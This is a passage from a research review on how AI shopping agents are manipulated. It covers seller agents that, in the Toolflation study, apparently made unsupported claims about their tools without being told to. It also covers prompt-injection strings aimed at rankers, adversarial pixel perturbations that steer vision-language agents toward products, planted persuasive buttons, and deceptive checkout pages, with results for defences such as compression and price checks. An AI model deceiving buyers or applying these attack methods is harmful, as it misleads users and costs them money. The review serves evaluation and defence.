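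Exaggeration is harder to classify because much of it can't be checked. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between software tools and tested the effect of praise that made no factual claim, such as calling a tool "world-class". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's selection rate by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as a verifiable specification did. Praise also made GPT-5.4-nano more likely to pick a tool whose size limit was too small for the job, from 16% of trials to 51%. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. In an earlier exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to the praise gave no further advantage.

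AI agents can make false claims without being told to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI seller agents write descriptions for ten competing data tools, with the sole instruction to get their tool selected more often. The researchers counted two kinds of error. A claim was unsupported if it contradicted the sample output the agent had seen, which suggests dishonesty. It was an overclaim if the tool failed to return the promised information for most products, which the agent might not have known.

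Sellers running on all five models exaggerated, but those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further. As these sellers' descriptions became nearly identical, the buying agents increasingly chose by position in the list. On the Amazon tools, the share of questions for which buyers picked a tool that could supply the answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. When sellers ran on the other four models, buyers kept their success rate. All the sellers in this test rewrote their descriptions at once, whereas Allouah and colleagues changed one listing and left its rivals alone. The gains in ACES might shrink or disappear if every seller used the same tactic.

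Whether text written for the machine deceives anyone depends more on its content than on its intended reader. Some StealthRank strings end with a direct order to the ranker, which is a form of prompt injection. GEO-Bench also includes a summary written for a language model, but it may only restate what the product is.

Researchers disagree about how to label these cases, and the labels can change a detector's score. Nimase and colleagues count adding quotations, citations, statistics and an authoritative tone as "white-hat" rewriting, meaning legitimate optimisation. Yu, Zeng and colleagues count the same four changes as manipulation, because the rewriting model tends to invent or inflate the material it adds. They treat four other changes, such as simpler language and smoother sentences, as legitimate.

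SCI-Defense flagged 69.8% of rewrites with added quotations, 12.7% with citations, 2.7% with statistics and 2.1% with an authoritative tone. Yu, Zeng and colleagues count these flags as correct detections and treat only the other four types of rewrite as legitimate, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Counting all eight types as legitimate would raise that rate to 11.8%. Neither label works well for a whole method, since an added quotation can be useful to a buyer if it really comes from a named reviewer but is a lie if it was invented. Checking each added claim would be slower but would settle many of these cases.

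*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition of an attack. The researchers argue that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not in method, and they count a rewritten web document as an attack even if it preserves every fact. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that use the rewritten document as a source. It averaged 50.3% over five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without a rate for the original documents to compare it with, we can't tell how much the rewriting helped.

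The defence reduced the attack success rate to 6.2%. This is a success if every rewritten document counts as an attack, but if accurate rewriting is acceptable, the defence kept many truthful documents out of the answers because of their style.

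## Do near-invisible changes to a product image shift the choice?

A seller can also leave the description alone and alter the photograph so slightly that shoppers wouldn't notice. In tests so far, such changes work very well when the manipulator can prepare them using the agent's own model or a closely related one. Without that access, they have shifted choices by 0 to about 19 percentage points.

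In this research, a "near-invisible" edit changes each of a pixel's three colour values only slightly. Jiang and colleagues and Seip and Hein both limit the change to at most about 3% of the 0 to 255 range. Seip and Hein expect people either to miss the change or to take it for a slightly poor photograph. Visible edits are a separate category, which includes the false badges in *Who Pays the Price?* and the restaged product photographs in *Visual Persuasion* (2026), where the surroundings become more appealing but the product stays the same.

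### How a faint change alters what a model sees

A VLM's image encoder divides a picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. The language model combines these numbers with the text. If altered pixels push the numbers towards those a different picture would produce, the model may respond as if it had received that other picture.

Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A very simple encoder might take 10,000 pixel values, add half of them and subtract the other half. A manipulator who knows which are which can raise every added value by 3 and lower every subtracted value by 3, which moves the total by 30,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 300. A person would see the same faint grain in both cases. Real encoders are far more complicated, but this helps explain why random noise had so little effect in the control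 test by Qian and Kang.

The manipulator therefore needs to know how the encoder responds to each pixel, or to have another encoder that responds in a similar way.

### Why the effect may not carry over

The usual substitute for the agent's own model is CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. Many VLMs use image encoders of this type.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the effect transfers to a second model only if the altered picture changes the output of that model's encoder, which may divide the picture differently or have been trained on different data. The language model must then use the changed parts when it produces its answer.

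They also compared which squares of a picture mattered most to different models. For each pair of models, they took the most important fifth of the squares from each and divided the number of squares in both sets by the number in at least one. Comparisons of two CLIP encoders with another encoder and with the VLM LLaVA gave scores of about 0.10 to 0.16. Two randomly chosen sets of the same size would score about 0.11, so the overlap was hardly more than chance. A change concentrated on the squares that matter to one model could easily fall on squares that another barely uses.

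*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that image changes designed to produce a particular answer transferred notably better between models with similar image encoders, while results for other pairs varied drastically. In tests that matched pictures with captions, *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that good transfer from one model to another did not guarantee good transfer in the other direction. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which images meant to break models' safety rules had little or no effect on other models, even when researchers prepared the images on eight models at once.

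Zhang and colleagues count an attack as transferring if the second model gives any wrong answer. But a seller needs the agent to choose the seller's product, and a photograph that merely confuses the agent may lose the sale.

### How much of the CPS effect comes from the image?

Jiang and colleagues prepared their images using a set of public CLIP-type encoders and tested them on agents running other models. In their main experiment, each page had eight films or products, and GPT-4.1 also rewrote the target's description using the agent's responses as feedback. The table shows how often the agent picked the target in 100 rounds per model and environment.

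| Agent's model | Films, text only | Films, text and image | Shopping, text only | Shopping, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

The headline figure is 71%, but rewriting the text alone reached 67%. Averaged over the table, the rate is 44.3% with only the text changed and 47.8% with both text and image changed. If the clean rate was close to the 12.5% chance rate, text alone accounts for about 90% of the total rise. The image probably adds something, since the joint rate is higher in seven of the eight comparisons and equal in the other, although most of the individual gaps are small enough to be luck.

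GPT-4.1 may have favoured the rewritten descriptions partly because it wrote them. But an older method called MPMA, which adds crude superlatives to a description, produced almost the same pattern in the shopping test: 70% for GPT-4.1, 57% for GPT-4.1-Mini, 28% for Qwen and 17% for Pixtral. The two OpenAI models may simply respond more strongly to persuasive text. The elaborate method was also hardly more effective on GPT-4.1 than MPMA's superlatives.

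The image-only test is better evidence of the pixels' effect because it includes clean runs. GPT-4.1's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen-2.5-VL's from 6.5% to 25.3%. The altered photographs suggested a feature that the user had asked for, so a seller who guessed the request wrong would probably gain less.

Adding the image to the text raised Qwen's rate by 6 and 8 points, less than half the shift from images alone. This suggests that the effects of the two channels overlap more than they reinforce each other, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' description. The comparison is rough because the requests differed between the two experiments.

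Changing what a model perceives is also easier than changing what it picks. Jiang and colleagues made GPT-4.1 mistake one object for another in 62.5% of cases, compared with 70% for Qwen-2.5-VL and 30% for Pixtral-Large. With GPT-4.1, the success rate was highest for cats and dogs (95%) and lowest for bicycles and motorcycles (45%). GPT-4.1 misperceived pictures almost as often as Qwen did, yet its choices shifted less than half as much. The agent could also use the text on the page, so misperceiving the photograph didn't necessarily change its choice.

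### A detector that has to name one of eight

Since crude superlatives raise selection so well, the main advantage of CPS is that it's harder to notice. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a page of eight items, told it that one was manipulated and asked it to name the most suspicious. Guessing would find the target 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 found it in 26% of trials when CPS had altered both text and image, 20% when only the image had changed and 18.5% when only the text had. It found the MPMA listings in 97% to 98% of trials.

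CPS is clearly much less conspicuous than a string of superlatives. But this task doesn't measure false alarms, because every page contains a manipulated item and the detector must always pick one. Most pages in a real shop would presumably contain no manipulated items, and a useful detector would have to avoid flagging them. The 12.5% baseline is also imperfect, since the detector might have picked some of the same items before anyone altered them.

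A shop could also check a listing on many pages instead of one, but the average detection rate of 26% doesn't show whether this would help. If the detector flagged every CPS listing on 26 pages out of 100, each would soon stand out, because its competitors would be flagged on only about 11 pages each. If it always flagged the same quarter of CPS listings and never flagged the rest, repeated checks would add nothing.

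Jiang and colleagues call their figure an upper bound on detection because the detector knew a manipulation was present. That bound holds for GPT-4.1 looking at the finished page, but a shop could also compare the photograph with an earlier version or use software designed to find unusual pixel patterns.

### Much larger shifts with access to the model

White-box access makes image manipulation far more powerful. In *Phi*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) used it to make open models express chosen opinions about pictures, for example that a city scene looked hectic and overwhelming. Seip and Hein used the same kind of access in a shopping setting.

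The PRAC method alters pixels so that the model gives more attention to the target's photograph. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word the model produces. The manipulator doesn't have to specify where the agent should click, which would be difficult because the target's position on the page varies.

The 40 targets came from ten fashion categories. The test placed targets in every position on five-product pages and used five system prompts, for a total of 5,000 pages per model. The researchers prepared the images with only one of those system prompts, but they assumed that the manipulator knows the general layout of the shop's page.

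The average selection rate rose from 20.7% to 83.7%. On the mock accommodation site, with eight listings per page, it rose from 11.2% to 50.5%. In the next table, each model's shop figures are averages over the five system prompts, calculated from the published results.

| Agent's model | Shop, clean | Shop, altered | Booking site, clean | Booking site, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.3% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 89.4% |
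| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.9% | 79.3% | 9.8% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.0% | 97.7% | 13.9% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 20.8% | 69.1% | 12.4% | 33.0% |

These shifts are very large for a change to one photograph. By comparison, a visible text overlay with an instruction to choose the product reached only 35.5% in the shop. An alternative white-box method that pushes the model directly towards a prepared answer reached 61.1%. Rewording the user's request changed PRAC's results by at most about one point.

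The booking average of 50.5% is a poor summary because the shift was about 81 points for Qwen3-VL but only about 16 for GLM-4.6V. The site's prices, ratings and smaller pictures may explain why the effect was weaker on three of the models, but Qwen3-VL was as easy to steer as before.

Seip and Hein found that PRAC raised the target photograph's share of the attention paid to the screenshot from 6.4% to 21.2%, as intended. On clean pages, agents tended to choose products that received a lot of attention. Among the five products ranked by attention, the chosen one had an average rank of 1.4 to 2.2, depending on the model. A random choice would average 3, although the paper gives this figure as 2.5. EvoCUA's choices on clean pages were the least closely linked to attention, and it was also the hardest model to manipulate. This fits the proposed mechanism, though four models are too few to establish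 a pattern.

PRAC worked better on products that the agent already picked fairly often, so a seller whose product the agent usually ignores might gain less than average. Halving the limit on the size of the pixel changes cut Qwen3-VL's selection rate from 98.6% to 60.3% on a subset of 12 targets under the main system prompt.

Larger and newer models were also susceptible, but less so. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL picked altered targets 71.5% to 80.3% of the time, depending on the type of system prompt. Seip and Hein think a longer search for the best image would close the gap with the smaller versions. They also tried the newer Qwen3.5-9B, in which only a quarter of the layers use the kind of attention that PRAC targets. The rate at which it picked the target still rose from about 24% to about 67%.

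### Compression works better than warnings

Seip and Hein tested two defences that change the agent's instructions. In the first, an instruction hierarchy, they told the model to give its system prompt and the user priority over anything it finds on the web. In the second, a reflection prompt, they showed the model its choice and asked it to reconsider. They separately tested the effect of compressing the image as an ordinary JPEG. The results below are for the main system prompt.

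| Condition | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 19.5% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| PRAC image, no defence | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| With instruction hierarchy | 91.9% | 78.9% | 97.5% | 67.9% |
| With reflection prompt | 66.6% | 82.3% | 93.5% | 62.3% |
| After JPEG compression | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| PRAC image prepared for compression, then compressed | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% |

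The instruction hierarchy made little difference, which isn't surprising, because a PRAC image contains no instruction for the model to reject. Reflection helped Qwen3-VL most, but the model sees the same altered photograph when it reconsiders, and it still picked the target two-thirds of the time.

Compression almost eliminated the effect, even at a higher quality setting than the one in the table. This is a serious limitation of the 83.7% result, because many shops routinely compress uploaded photographs. A manipulator who expects compression can recover part of the effect. The average over the four models was then 41.3%, about 20 points above the clean rate, compared with about 66 points above it for uncompressed images. The 41.3% figure assumes that the manipulator prepared the image for the right level of compression.

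Seip and Hein are reluctant to call compression a practical defence because this recovery is only partial and stronger processing might make it harder for an agent to read small text or fine detail. They leave open how much harder. A shop that compresses only the product photographs would avoid most of this problem, since the text on its page would stay sharp.

### From one model to another

PRAC needs white-box access to a model, but not always to the exact one the agent runs on. Companies often download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own purposes. Seip and Hein prepared images using the original models and tested those images on four fine-tuned versions.

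Three of these models were almost as easy to manipulate as the originals. PEARL and SEA-LION, both fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, stayed within about one percentage point of its selection rate, and GLM-4.6V-FDM stayed within three points of GLM-4.6V's. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, also a version of Qwen3-VL, was harder to manipulate. It picked the altered target 57.8% of the time with system prompts that asked for reasoning and 35.0% with prompts that asked only for an action, compared with 94.4% and 80.8% for the original. Some kinds of further training evidently weaken the effect, but Cosmos-Reason2 still picked altered targets more often than clean ones, which it chose about 20% of the time.

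A seller also won't know which model each shopper's agent uses, so Seip and Hein made images to work on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL at once. The selection rate was 5 to 24 points lower than with images made for one model, but the same image could steer all three.

PRAC images didn't work on the two commercial models the researchers tried. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate with the altered images was 0.8 to 4.0 points above the clean rate, depending on the type of system prompt. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was 2.9 to 4.4 points below. The researchers chose these models because they are among the smallest commercial ones and so probably the closest in size to the open models. They didn't test larger commercial models, but the results give no sign that a PRAC image would work on a model unrelated to those used to make it.

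Jiang and colleagues' images had a smaller effect but transferred to GPT-4.1, whose internals they couldn't see. A plausible reason is that CPS changes what the picture appears to show, and encoders trained on similar captioned images may interpret the altered picture in partly similar ways. PRAC instead targets attention inside particular language models, which may not resemble one another. The studies also used different commercial models and requests, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

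### Did the earlier methods fail?

Seip and Hein also tried two earlier image methods in their shop, and neither helped its targets. Agents picked AgentAttack's targets 19.7% of the time and TRAP's 17.6%, compared with 20.7% for the clean images. Both methods had scored well in their original studies.

Wu, Shah and colleagues introduced AgentAttack in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024). They wrote 200 tasks for agents on working websites, each with a specific goal for the manipulator, such as making the agent add an item to the cart or misreport its colour. They used only tasks that an agent could complete without interference, and started each one on the page where the altered content appeared. After a faint change to one image, agents did what the manipulator wanted in up to 67% of cases.

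The contradiction is smaller than it seems. Some of these attacks relied on white-box access to part of the agent, such as a captioner that turns pictures into text for the main model. Seip and Hein retested only the version that uses public CLIP encoders, for which Jiang and colleagues cite an original success rate of 10% on selected tasks. Seip and Hein also limited the pixel changes to half the size Wu and colleagues had allowed.

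Jiang and colleagues tested the CLIP version themselves and found selection rates of 10% to 20% in their main experiment, where chance was 12.5%. In the test with clean runs, it shifted GPT-4.1's choices by about one percentage point and Qwen-2.5-VL's not at all. Two groups using different models and pages found little or no effect, which is good evidence that this version has little effect on choices in free-choice shopping tasks.

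The case against TRAP is weaker. Kang and colleagues started with deliberately unattractive pictures, while Seip and Hein started with ordinary product photographs. TRAP redraws the whole picture, and Seip and Hein report that the redrawn pictures often looked unnatural. A generator that improves a bad picture could easily spoil a good one, so TRAP could succeed in the first test and fail in the second even if both tests were done correctly.

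The setting also changed, from a strip of four pictures to a full shop page, and so did the models. A fairer test of TRAP would score the same redrawn images in both settings with the same model. If the model favored them in the strip but not on the page, the setting would be the likely cause. If it favored them in neither, the method may depend on the older models or the poor starting pictures.

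Retest conditions can also lower a method's measured success. Seip and Hein's version of Chameleon, another white-box method, reached 31.1%, about 10 points above the clean rate. But they restricted its pixel changes to a quarter of the original limit and simplified how it prepares images. Their comparison is fair under equal limits, but it doesn't show the most that each method can achieve.

### Ordinary crops and lighting

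A seller may be able to shift the choice with ordinary edits instead of hidden patterns. In *C3H*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used edits common in product photography, such as cropping a picture or adjusting its lighting, and removed or reordered words in the item's text. They prepared these edits with public encoders, without testing them on the target model, VIP5, which is a small system that ranks items for users, not a web agent. They measured the share of users for whom the target item appeared in the top 20.

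| Change to the target | Short videos | Beauty products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Image only | 16–17% | 2.0–3.6% |
| Text only | 18% | 1.3–1.5% |
| Image and text | 27% | 2.9–6.2% |
| Random user activity (RandAttack) | 17% | 1.2–1.7% |

The ranges cover two ways of prompting the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that text edits matter more for videos, which have long captions, and image edits matter more for beauty products, which have short titles. Unlike in CPS, the image contributes a good deal in both cases.

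The video results are less impressive when compared with the last row, though. RandAttack, an older method that tampers with records of user activity at random, did about as well as the image or text edits alone. The researchers chose targets that the model did not already rank highly. These started at 0%, so any change to the ranking could only help them. Only combining the image and text edits, which added another 10 points, clearly beat RandAttack. For beauty products, the image edits alone did beat RandAttack, but the gain was small and the test had only 14 targets.

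Guan and colleagues then gave the same edited listings to Qwen2-VL-2B, which has a different image encoder. Their method outperformed all 15 older methods in four of six comparisons, so at least part of its advantage seems to carry over between models.

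## What changes when the agent's pick can be plainly wrong?

In the PRAC tests, an agent swayed by an altered photograph still picked the kind of product the user had asked for. But if a user asks for the cheapest jacket and the agent buys a more expensive one, the agent has failed, even if the jacket is good.

A fixed answer also makes the score easier to interpret. In a free-choice task, the selection rate with the manipulation includes many picks the agent would have made anyway. A competent agent should rarely pick the wrong item in the clean condition of a right-answer task, so there is little to subtract and the attack success rate (ASR) is nearly the same as the selection shift.

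A wrong pick is good evidence of manipulation only if the right one is easy to find. In the ACES tests, GPT-4o picked a worse listing in about a quarter of trials when the best one was only 1% cheaper. Agents often fail at whole shopping trips without any interference, so a wrong purchase there is much weaker evidence of manipulation.

### Asking for the cheapest item

E-ShopBench makes the right answer easy to find. Each of its 200 scenarios has one item that costs $10 to $50 and another that costs $200 to $2,000, on simulated Amazon, eBay and Taobao pages. The user asks for the cheapest item, and the manipulation succeeds if the agent clicks on the expensive one. If the agent then buys it, the user overpays by at least $150.

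Qian and Kang altered only the expensive item's photograph, changing each colour value by at most about 3%, the same limit that other studies use. The price stayed on the page. They designed the alteration to make the model click on the expensive item and to make the photograph resemble pictures of cheap goods to the image encoder.

The table shows how often agents picked the expensive item. Mobile-Agent-v2 operates phone apps from screenshots. The researchers had white-box access to its model, Qwen-VL-Chat, but only black-box access to the other three models.

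| Manipulation | Mobile-Agent-v2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| "Best Deal" text on the image | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| Pop-up | 45% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Altered photograph, made with one open model | 76% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Altered photograph, made with two open models | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

AppAgent, a second phone agent whose internals the researchers could see, rose from 4% to 79%. The shifts were 75 to 78 percentage points in the white-box tests and 33 to 39 points in the black-box tests.

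Photographs made with one open model worked less well on the commercial models than a visible pop-up did. Using a second open model roughly tripled their success rate on GPT-4o, but adding more models raised it only to 45%.

Qian and Kang attribute their results to what they call visual dominance, in which the picture outweighs the price text. Part of their method targets the link between appearance and price, but that part may not be essential. X-Transfer, a general method that doesn't focus specifically on prices, reached 76% on Mobile-Agent-v2 and 36% on GPT-4o in their comparison.

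The agents' explanations suggest more than one kind of error. In 45% of the successful cases the researchers inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but described the item as a basic option or better value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached a neighbouring item's price to the target. Qian and Kang acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice, so these shares are only suggestive.

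### Why 41% is a large effect

GPT-4o wrongly picked the more expensive of two items in 2% of 200 scenarios when the photograph was unaltered, and in 41% when it was altered. That is an increase from about 4 wrong picks to 82, so the altered photograph must have changed the answer from right to wrong in at least 78 scenarios. The 2% rate is the right baseline because the agent can read both prices and almost always picks the lower one. Comparing 41% with the 50% chance rate would wrongly suggest that the altered photograph had made the agent less likely to pick the expensive item.

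GPT-4o's odds of picking the expensive item rose from about 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of roughly 34. This factor is imprecise because it depends on so few clean errors. With three errors it would be 46, and with five it would be 27. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a product's odds of being picked by about 2.9 with Claude Sonnet 4. Even 27 is far larger than that, although the models and tasks differ.

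When the rate is below 50%, the photograph might be attracting the agent to the expensive item, or it might only be confusing the agent so badly that it guesses. If GPT-4o guessed on about 81% of pages and behaved normally on the rest, it would pick the expensive item 41% of the time. Guessing can't explain the 82% rate on Mobile-Agent-v2, because an agent that guessed on every page would reach only 50%.

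A page with more items would help to show whether the agent is guessing or is drawn to the photograph. With eight items, an agent that guessed on every page would pick the target 12.5% of the time, and its other mistakes would be spread over the six remaining wrong items. An agent drawn to the photograph would keep picking the target. The user overpays in either case, but a seller gains much less from an agent's confusion when the page has many items.

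Qian and Kang also tried other requests in a smaller side test. The altered photograph succeeded about 68% of the time when the user asked for an item strictly under $50, 91% for something "budget-friendly", and 95% for the best deal as soon as possible. A precise request seems to protect the user somewhat. However, the best deal isn't always the cheapest item, so some of those picks may not have been mistakes, and the clean rate for that request could be well above 2%. Qian and Kang advise against comparing these figures with the main results.

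### What a seller would have to know

In E-ShopBench, the manipulator knows where the target will appear on the screen, either from the screenshot used in the test or from a fixed page template. A real seller uploads a photograph once, and the shop then shows it in many positions, next to different products and on screens of different sizes. The PRAC tests, which varied the target's position and its rivals, are closer to these conditions. Qian and Kang say a changing layout may reduce their method's success.

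The commercial models also received only one screenshot and an instruction, and returned click coordinates. They couldn't open a product page, see the price again in the cart or go back. A full agent has more chances to notice that it is about to spend $500 instead of $30, though it also has more chances to fail for other reasons.

All of these models are old. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version from June 2024. E-ShopBench shows that faint changes could override an explicit request on models from that period, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with an agent in late 2026. PRAC images, which rely on a different mechanism, had almost no effect on the two newer commercial models that Seip and Hein tried.

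The agent's access to the page text also affects the success rate. In a preliminary comparison, the altered photograph succeeded 82% of the time when Mobile-Agent-v2 saw only a screenshot and 52% when it also received the page's structure. With the structure alone, the rate was 13%. The agent never received the photograph in that setup, so the 13% probably reflects ordinary errors or some other feature of the test, and the clean rate of 4% may not apply to every setup.

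### Checking the price before the click

When a task has a fixed answer, software can defend against manipulation by checking the agent's pick. If the user wants the cheapest item, for example, the software can read the prices separately and compare them with the pick. This check doesn't work for a request like "a good speaker", because there is nothing definite to compare the pick with.

Qian and Kang describe their version, Verify-then-Act, as checking critical requirements with separate, rule-based software before the agent acts. They compared it with image processing and with encoders trained to resist small changes. They report results for Mobile-Agent-v2.

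| Defence | Expensive item picked, altered photograph | Correct picks, clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Slight blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP, a resistant encoder | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO, another resistant model | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Compression barely helped here, though it nearly eliminated PRAC's effect. The two studies used different methods and models, so a shop can't assume from the PRAC result that compressing photographs will stop every manipulation of this kind.

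The price check worked much better but raised the agent's failure rate on unaltered pages from 4% to 12%. If all failures are equally bad, the check reduces total failures only when more than about 10% of pages contain an altered photograph. Some of the extra failures may be refusals to buy, which harm the user less than an expensive mistake. A more reliable price reader would also improve this trade-off.

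A check on the agent's pick has to be independent of the manipulated content. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested agents with an evaluator, a second component that reviews what the agent has done and can make it try again. The evaluator reduced successful attacks by 23% in relative terms when the manipulator didn't target it. When the manipulator targeted both components, attacks succeeded more often than without an evaluator. Agents that search through several possible actions had a similar problem, and the relative increases in attack success for the two designs were 15% to 20%. A component that reads the listed price as text is harder to fool with a doctored photograph than one that looks at the photograph again.

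### Failures other than buying the wrong product

E-ShopBench counts one kind of error, a click on the wrong product. Other benchmarks also define failure clearly, but they count a much wider range of actions as failures.

The 200 tasks by Wu and colleagues take place on shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted persuasive text beside a button or link that leads to another website. Their benchmark is unrelated to the TRAP image study by Kang, Yeon and Singh. WebDecept, the framework in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, adds deceptive elements to the OneStopShop site. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *DECEPTICON*, tested dark patterns, which are page designs that steer users towards what the site's owner wants, such as a preselected extra.

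| Benchmark | What counts as a success for the manipulator | Does the score measure a choice among products? |
|---|---|---|
| E-ShopBench | The agent clicks on the expensive item | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | The final page or answer meets the manipulator's goal | In some tasks |
| Korgul and colleagues | The agent clicks once on the planted button or link | No |
| WebDecept | The agent uses a deceptive element, or proceeds to checkout with an unwanted item or a wrong total | No |
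| DECEPTICON | The agent triggers the dark pattern | Not separately |

The clean rate is close to zero in most of these benchmarks, but for a different reason than in E-ShopBench, where the agent could have picked the expensive item on a clean page and almost never did. In Korgul and colleagues' test, the clean rate is zero by construction because a clean page has no planted button to click, so the rate doesn't measure the agent's competence. They measure competence separately, by how many tasks the agent completes without interference.

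In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the manipulator tries either to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its price, material or number of reviews, or to make it act, for example by choosing the item, avoiding it or leaving a review. A script checks the final state of the site or the agent's answer to determine whether the manipulation succeeded. The highest success rate, 67%, is therefore not a rate of wrong purchases. It is also best treated as a result for older agents, since those tested ran on models such as GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

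### Clicks on a planted button

Korgul and colleagues combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 persuasive texts, which gave 630 runs per model. The tasks took place on copies of six well-known sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. The agents read the page's accessibility tree and saw no images.

| Model | Clicked on the planted element | Completed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
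| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

The average is 25%. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-lowest rate, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too unreliable to reach or use the planted element. GPT-5's low rate is better evidence of resistance because GPT-5 could do the tasks. Across all six models, 639 of the 3,780 runs reached the 35-step limit after the agent had encountered the planted text. These runs count as failures for the manipulator even if the text kept the agent from finishing the user's task.

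In a controlled comparison on one email task, agents clicked planted buttons far more often than planted links. Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked buttons in 46% of runs and links in 6%, and the gap was similar for the other two models tested. The agents may therefore have been responding to the button itself as well as to the persuasive text. A control using a button with neutral wording would show how much the persuasive text added.

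None of this measures a choice among products. In the three tasks on the Amazon copy, the agent has to find the most expensive console and then summarise its description, list its pros and cons or look for a discount code. The request determines which console is right, but the ASR doesn't depend on which one the agent opens.

In the study's transfer results, texts that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1 in 88.8% of cases, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on GPT-5 in only 26.0%. This asymmetry arises because DeepSeek-R1 was misled more often overall. Both percentages count the same combinations of task and text, the 71 or so that misled both models, but the first divides them by the 80 that misled GPT-5 and the second by the 273 that misled DeepSeek-R1. Starting with texts that mislead GPT-5, as Korgul and colleagues suggest, is still a good way to find texts that work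 widely.

### Paying the wrong total

WebDecept comes closer to a purchase, with 45 tasks that run from finding a product to checkout. Some tasks have a right answer, such as finding the highest-rated earphones on a page, while others are looser, such as finding something suitable for Halloween. The researchers added seven kinds of deception, one at a time. The safety violation rate is the share of runs with an unsafe action, counting only runs that reached the deception.

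Each agent worked under two sets of instructions. The first only warned that websites might be untrustworthy. The second gave specific rules, such as checking before payment that the cart held only what the user had requested and that the total was correct. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is the violation rate with the warning and the second is the rate with the rules.

| Model | Promotional pop-up | Item added to the cart | Total raised by 20% |
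|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 6% | 100%, 14% | 100%, 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 11% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62%, 41% | 100%, 27% | 100%, 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58%, 21% | 100%, 19% | 100%, 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100%, 34% | 100%, 26% | 100%, 83% |

With only a warning, every agent that got far enough accepted the unwanted item and the inflated total. The rules helped greatly with unwanted items but little with inflated totals, even though they described the problem almost exactly. GPT-5.1 ignored every pop-up but still missed every 20% overcharge. It caught more overcharges when the total was 1.5 or 2 times the correct amount.

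Agents with the same violation rate can cause different amounts of harm. With the warning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a 100% violation rate on the inflated total, but GPT-5.1 completed 59% of its tasks in that test, while Gemini completed 26%. GPT-5.1 therefore probably overpaid more than twice as often, because it was better at reaching the checkout. Dividing violations by all runs would show this difference, though dividing by only the runs that reached the deception better isolates the agent's judgement.

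A lower violation rate can also come with fewer completed tasks. With the rules, GPT-5.1's rate for unwanted cart items fell from 100% to 11%, but its task completion rate also fell, from 53% to 9%. Under the rules, the agent was supposed to stop when it found a problem, and it seems to have usually done so. In a few runs it removed the extra item and completed the purchase, which is presumably what most users would want.

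### Dark patterns and human shoppers

Each of DECEPTICON's 600 generated tasks has a clean version, without the dark pattern, as a control. In these controls, agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never triggered the unwanted outcome. Another 100 tasks use saved copies of real websites and have no clean version, because Cuvin and colleagues couldn't remove the patterns. Each agent attempted each task ten times.

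| | Triggered the pattern, generated tasks | Triggered the pattern, real websites | Completed the task, generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |
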